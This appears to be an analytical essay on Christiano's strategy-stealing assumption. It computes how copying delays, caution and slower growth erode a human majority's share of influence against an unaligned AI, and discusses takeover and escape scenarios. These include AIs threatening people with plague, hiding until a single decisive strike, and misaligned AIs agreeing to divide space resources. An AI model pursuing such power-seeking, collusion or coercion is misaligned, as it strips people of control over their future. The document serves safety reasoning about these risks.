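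People start with 99 times as much influence as the AI, and each economic doubling time of delay halves that ratio. Their share falls to 90% when the ratio reaches 9 to 1, after log₂(99/9), or about 3.5, doubling times. They reach parity with the AI after log₂ 99, or about 6.6, doubling times.

| Majority's share at the start | Doublings late before it loses a tenth of its share | Doublings late before parity | Parity at a 25-year doubling time | Parity at one year | Parity at one month |
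|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.6 | 6.6 | 166 years late | 6.6 years | 6.6 months |
| 90% | 1.1 | 3.2 | 79 years late | 3.2 years | 3.2 months |
| 75% | 0.5 | 1.6 | 40 years late | 19 months | 7 weeks |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 15 years late | 7 months | 18 days |

The 99% majority can delay copying 11 times as long as the 60% majority before it falls to parity. Starting with 90% instead of 99% would cut the delay it can tolerate by more than half. In the comments on his post, Christiano worried that people might hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. If the 99% majority gave away 9% of the world's resources this way, the delay it could tolerate would shrink by 3.5 doublings.

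The table assumes that everybody except the AI is late. If only one of Christiano's 99 human groups copies one doubling late, that group's share falls from 1% to about 0.5%. Almost all of what it loses goes to the other 98 human groups, so people's combined share barely changes. If all 99 groups are one doubling late, the AI gains everything they lose. Its share roughly doubles, and people's combined share falls to 98%.

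A few quick groups can protect people's combined share. Suppose ten of the 99 groups copy the AI immediately and the other 89 are ten doublings late. People still end up with 91%, but the ten quick groups have almost all of it. The other 89 groups, which started with 89% of the world's resources, are left with less than 1%. This outcome would be acceptable if we only compared people with unaligned AI, but most people would have lost nearly all their influence to other people.

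The majority calculations also assume that the unaligned AI always finds the best strategy first. If each of the hundred parties were equally likely to make each discovery, the AI would make one discovery in a hundred and have to copy the other 99. Delays would then set it back as much as anyone else, and people would keep 99% of influence on average. Copying delays therefore threaten the majority only if the AI regularly finds better strategies before people do.

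### What would make people late

Wei Dai asked Christiano how people could copy a strategy that they couldn't observe or understand. Christiano replied that their AI could use the same procedure that the unaligned AI had used to find its strategy, so it wouldn't need to watch and imitate the unaligned AI. If that works, the delay is only the time people need to get an equally capable AI that does what they want, with no added time for noticing a rival's success and working out the method.

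The most important source of delay is therefore the first failure on Christiano's list, that people may learn to build very capable AI before they learn to align it. He also considers it the most important failure overall. Suppose an aligned system always arrives six months after an equally capable unaligned one. With yearly doublings, a 99% majority falls to 98.6%. With monthly doublings, it falls to 61%, and a 90% majority falls to 12%. If nobody ever solves alignment, the delay never ends, and no starting share is large enough to withstand it.

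Dai still objected that an unaligned AI can plan directly for its final goal, while an AI that defers to people depends on their judgment about what is worth acquiring. Christiano answered that people who expected other parties' resources to prove more useful would want their own AI to gather the same resources. Dai replied that knowing this might not be enough. In Dai's example, a chess player facing a superhuman opponent may know that the opponent is taking the better positions and still be unable to respond without handing every decision to another machine. Christiano's answer is therefore reasonable only if people are willing to delegate. If they insist on two weeks of review before every important step, they lose less than 3% of their relative position if the economy doubles yearly and 27% if it doubles monthly.

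Caution also causes delay. Christiano's list includes recklessness, because an AI that doesn't care whether the world survives can use productive but dangerous methods that others avoid. He doesn't consider this a big problem, since it seems much easier to cause extinction deliberately than by accident. But that reason addresses only the risk of extinction, not the time that caution takes. If people test every new technology for three months and the AI doesn't, people fall a quarter of a doubling behind when the economy doubles yearly, and three doublings behind when it doubles monthly. A three-doubling delay reduces a 99% share of influence to 93%, and a 60% share to 16%.

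Some of the failures could slow people's growth instead of delaying it, which is worse. For example, people may refuse to acquire resources in ways they consider wrong. Christiano thinks that strong scruples like these probably violate the assumption, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone who lacks them. Suppose scruples lengthen people's doubling time from 12 months to 15 while the AI's stays at 12. People then fall one doubling further behind every five years. If they start with 99% of influence and the AI has the rest, their share falls to 50% after about 33 years and to 1% after about 66.

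Poor coordination could cause either a one-time delay or a lasting reduction in growth. Several unaligned AIs might have goals that are easy to state precisely, so they could agree on a compromise and pool their resources. People who don't yet know what they want would find it harder to agree on how to use whatever they produced together. Christiano suggests dividing the proceeds fairly, voting on how to use them, or holding lotteries that give one participant control of the whole. Taking an extra year to set up such arrangements would be a one-time delay, but if the arrangements remain less efficient than the AIs', people's resources will grow more slowly and the gap will keep widening. Christiano expects these solutions to work well enough, though he notes that many of them depend on people trusting one another or wanting similar things.

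Evan Hubinger's *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* (2020) adds that an aligned AI may pursue some of its owner's goals much better than others. To measure how good the AI is at a given goal, Hubinger ranks all possible actions by how well they serve that goal and finds the top fraction, *q*, from which a random choice would do as well as the AI. The AI's optimisation power for that goal is −log₂ *q*. An AI that does as well as a random pick from the top 1/1,024 has a power of 10, and one that matches the top eighth has a power of 3. The ranking gives more weight to simple actions than to complicated ones.

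Hubinger defines an AI as compatible with strategy-stealing if its power varies little across the goals people might give it. Present training methods tend to fail this test because they work better for goals that are easy to measure. Hubinger imagines an AI that obeys Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, but is much better at making money for Google than at improving the world. Competition might force Pichai to give it a lot of power anyway, and his other goals would lose out. People could then match a rival's growth without any delay and still be late in achieving the goals they wanted the growth for. Hubinger's units can't be converted into doublings, though, because they measure how hard it is to find an equally good action, not how much the action gains.

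Several items on Christiano's list have little to do with time. An AI that doesn't need living people could threaten them with a plague. People might be easier to persuade of a simple ideology than of subtle values. Changing what people want might also change what their AI does, and later generations might want different things. In Christiano's most worrying bargaining example, a party with 1% of the resources threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. If the threat succeeds, the majority with the other 99% loses as much as it would by copying 6.6 doublings late, however quickly it can copy.

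### Whether a one-time loss is tolerable

The last way Christiano says the assumption could fail is that people care about other things besides the long-run future. If an AI with 1% of the world's resources spends all of them on influencing the future and people spend only a tenth of theirs, he expects the AI to end up with about 10% of the influence. He calls this a one-time advantage that "doesn’t change the basic dynamics of strategy-stealing", and suggests that the majority might recover some of the lost influence by taxing savers.

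A fixed copying delay under steady growth also causes a one-time loss, so the same defence applies to it. The comparison suggests that Christiano might accept a delay of about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10), since this would give an AI the same advantage over its rivals as devoting ten times as large a share of its resources to the future as they do. That delay is 83 years if the economy doubles every 25 years, 3.3 years if it doubles every year, and about 100 days if it doubles every month.

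But the advantage is a one-time gain if people set aside a tenth of their resources for the future and let that tenth grow as fast as the AI's resources do. If they instead consume part of their income every year while the AI reinvests everything, the gap keeps growing. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, where people's capital grows by 18% a year, an AI that invested all of its output would grow by 40% a year and catch up with a 99% majority in 21 years. A 44% tax on the AI's output would leave it investing 56%, the same share as people invest, but people would have to impose the tax while they still had the power to do so.

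Dai objected that even a single loss could forfeit much of the universe's potential value. If people would, on reflection, wish they had cared more about the long run, then an AI that profits from their neglect is exploiting a mistake and taking something they would have wanted to keep. Dai also doubted that the AI would gain this advantage only once, since people's values may not be consistent over time. For example, someone who plans every year to start saving the next year falls further behind each year. Christiano replied that he also worried about people failing to understand or care about the long-term future.

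An undated essay, *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, sets a different threshold. It says that if humanity accidentally gave away half of its power, it could achieve only half of the future's potential value, but that this wouldn't be an existential catastrophe. A rival that kept growing faster would cause one. In one example, two investment firms start with $50 each, and one triples its money every year while the other doubles it. The slower firm has 40% of the total after one year and less than 2% after ten.

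By that standard, a 99% majority can tolerate a fixed delay of 6.6 doublings, which still leaves it with half of everything. Someone who shares Dai's concern would accept much less. If people are unwilling to lose even one percentage point to the AI, their limit is about one doubling, which takes them from 99% to 98%. With yearly doublings, these limits are about six and a half years and one year.

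Dai's objection is weaker if a modest share of the future would give people most of what they want, and stronger if the future's value rises in proportion to their share, because one percent of the reachable universe is an enormous amount to lose. Both standards assume that the loss lasts. If people regain the lost share when growth slows, as they can when nobody has claimed new resources in the meantime, even Dai's standard would permit a longer delay.

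### Stopping the leader instead of copying it

The limits on tolerable delay matter less if the majority can respond without copying. Christiano points out at the end of his post that a large coalition can stop a minority from carrying out a harmful strategy instead of copying it.

The majority can respond quite slowly, as long as it acts before it loses its advantage. Suppose people need three times the AI's resources to stop it. A majority that starts with 99% of resources has enough until the AI's resources have doubled about five times relative to its own. If the AI's resources double every month and people's hardly grow, the majority has about five months to notice the danger, agree on a response and act. A 90% majority has about seven weeks. A 60% majority starts with only one and a half times the AI's resources, so under this assumption it can't stop the AI even if it acts immediately.

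The threefold requirement is only an illustration, and the real figure depends on how easy it is to attack or defend. Commenters on Christiano's post argued that a hostile group could hide until it was ready to wipe out its opponents in a single strike. The opponents would then have no time to copy the strategy or stop it, whatever their share of resources, so the outcome would depend on how soon they discovered the group.

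Stopping a minority also requires more cooperation than copying it. The groups in Taylor's proof can copy without coordinating, but to stop an AI, enough of them have to act together, even if each would rather keep trading with it and leave stopping it to others. A similar problem comes up in recent discussions of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy and government. Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues that even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative, those representatives wouldn't necessarily solve important collective action problems in people's favour. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025) likewise treats such representatives as helpful but insufficient. If these arguments are right, giving every group an AI as good as the leader's would help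 the groups copy the leader more than it would help them stop it.

The AI systems might also divide resources by agreement among themselves. A reader's comment on the 2026 scenario describes an agreement that lets one misaligned AI use up to 25% of the resources in space and another up to 50%, which could leave people with as little as a quarter. For slow copying alone to reduce a majority's share from 99% to a quarter, the majority would have to be 8.2 doublings late. In the scenario, escape, theft and alliances between AI systems matter at least as much as growth does.

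A majority that can't shorten its copying delay might still be able to lengthen the leader's doubling time. If a majority that starts with 99% of the total always copies a year late, monthly doublings leave it with 2.4%. If it could hold everyone to one doubling a year, it would keep 98%. Christiano gives a reason to think that such a slowdown would sacrifice little in the very long run. Faster expansion into space would secure more resources, but he expects people's decisions to change its timing by only decades, which is short compared with the timescale of astronomical events. However, people alive today might give up a great deal of wealth and medical progress. The slowdown would also have to bind the leader, because followers who slowed down alone would fall further behind every month.
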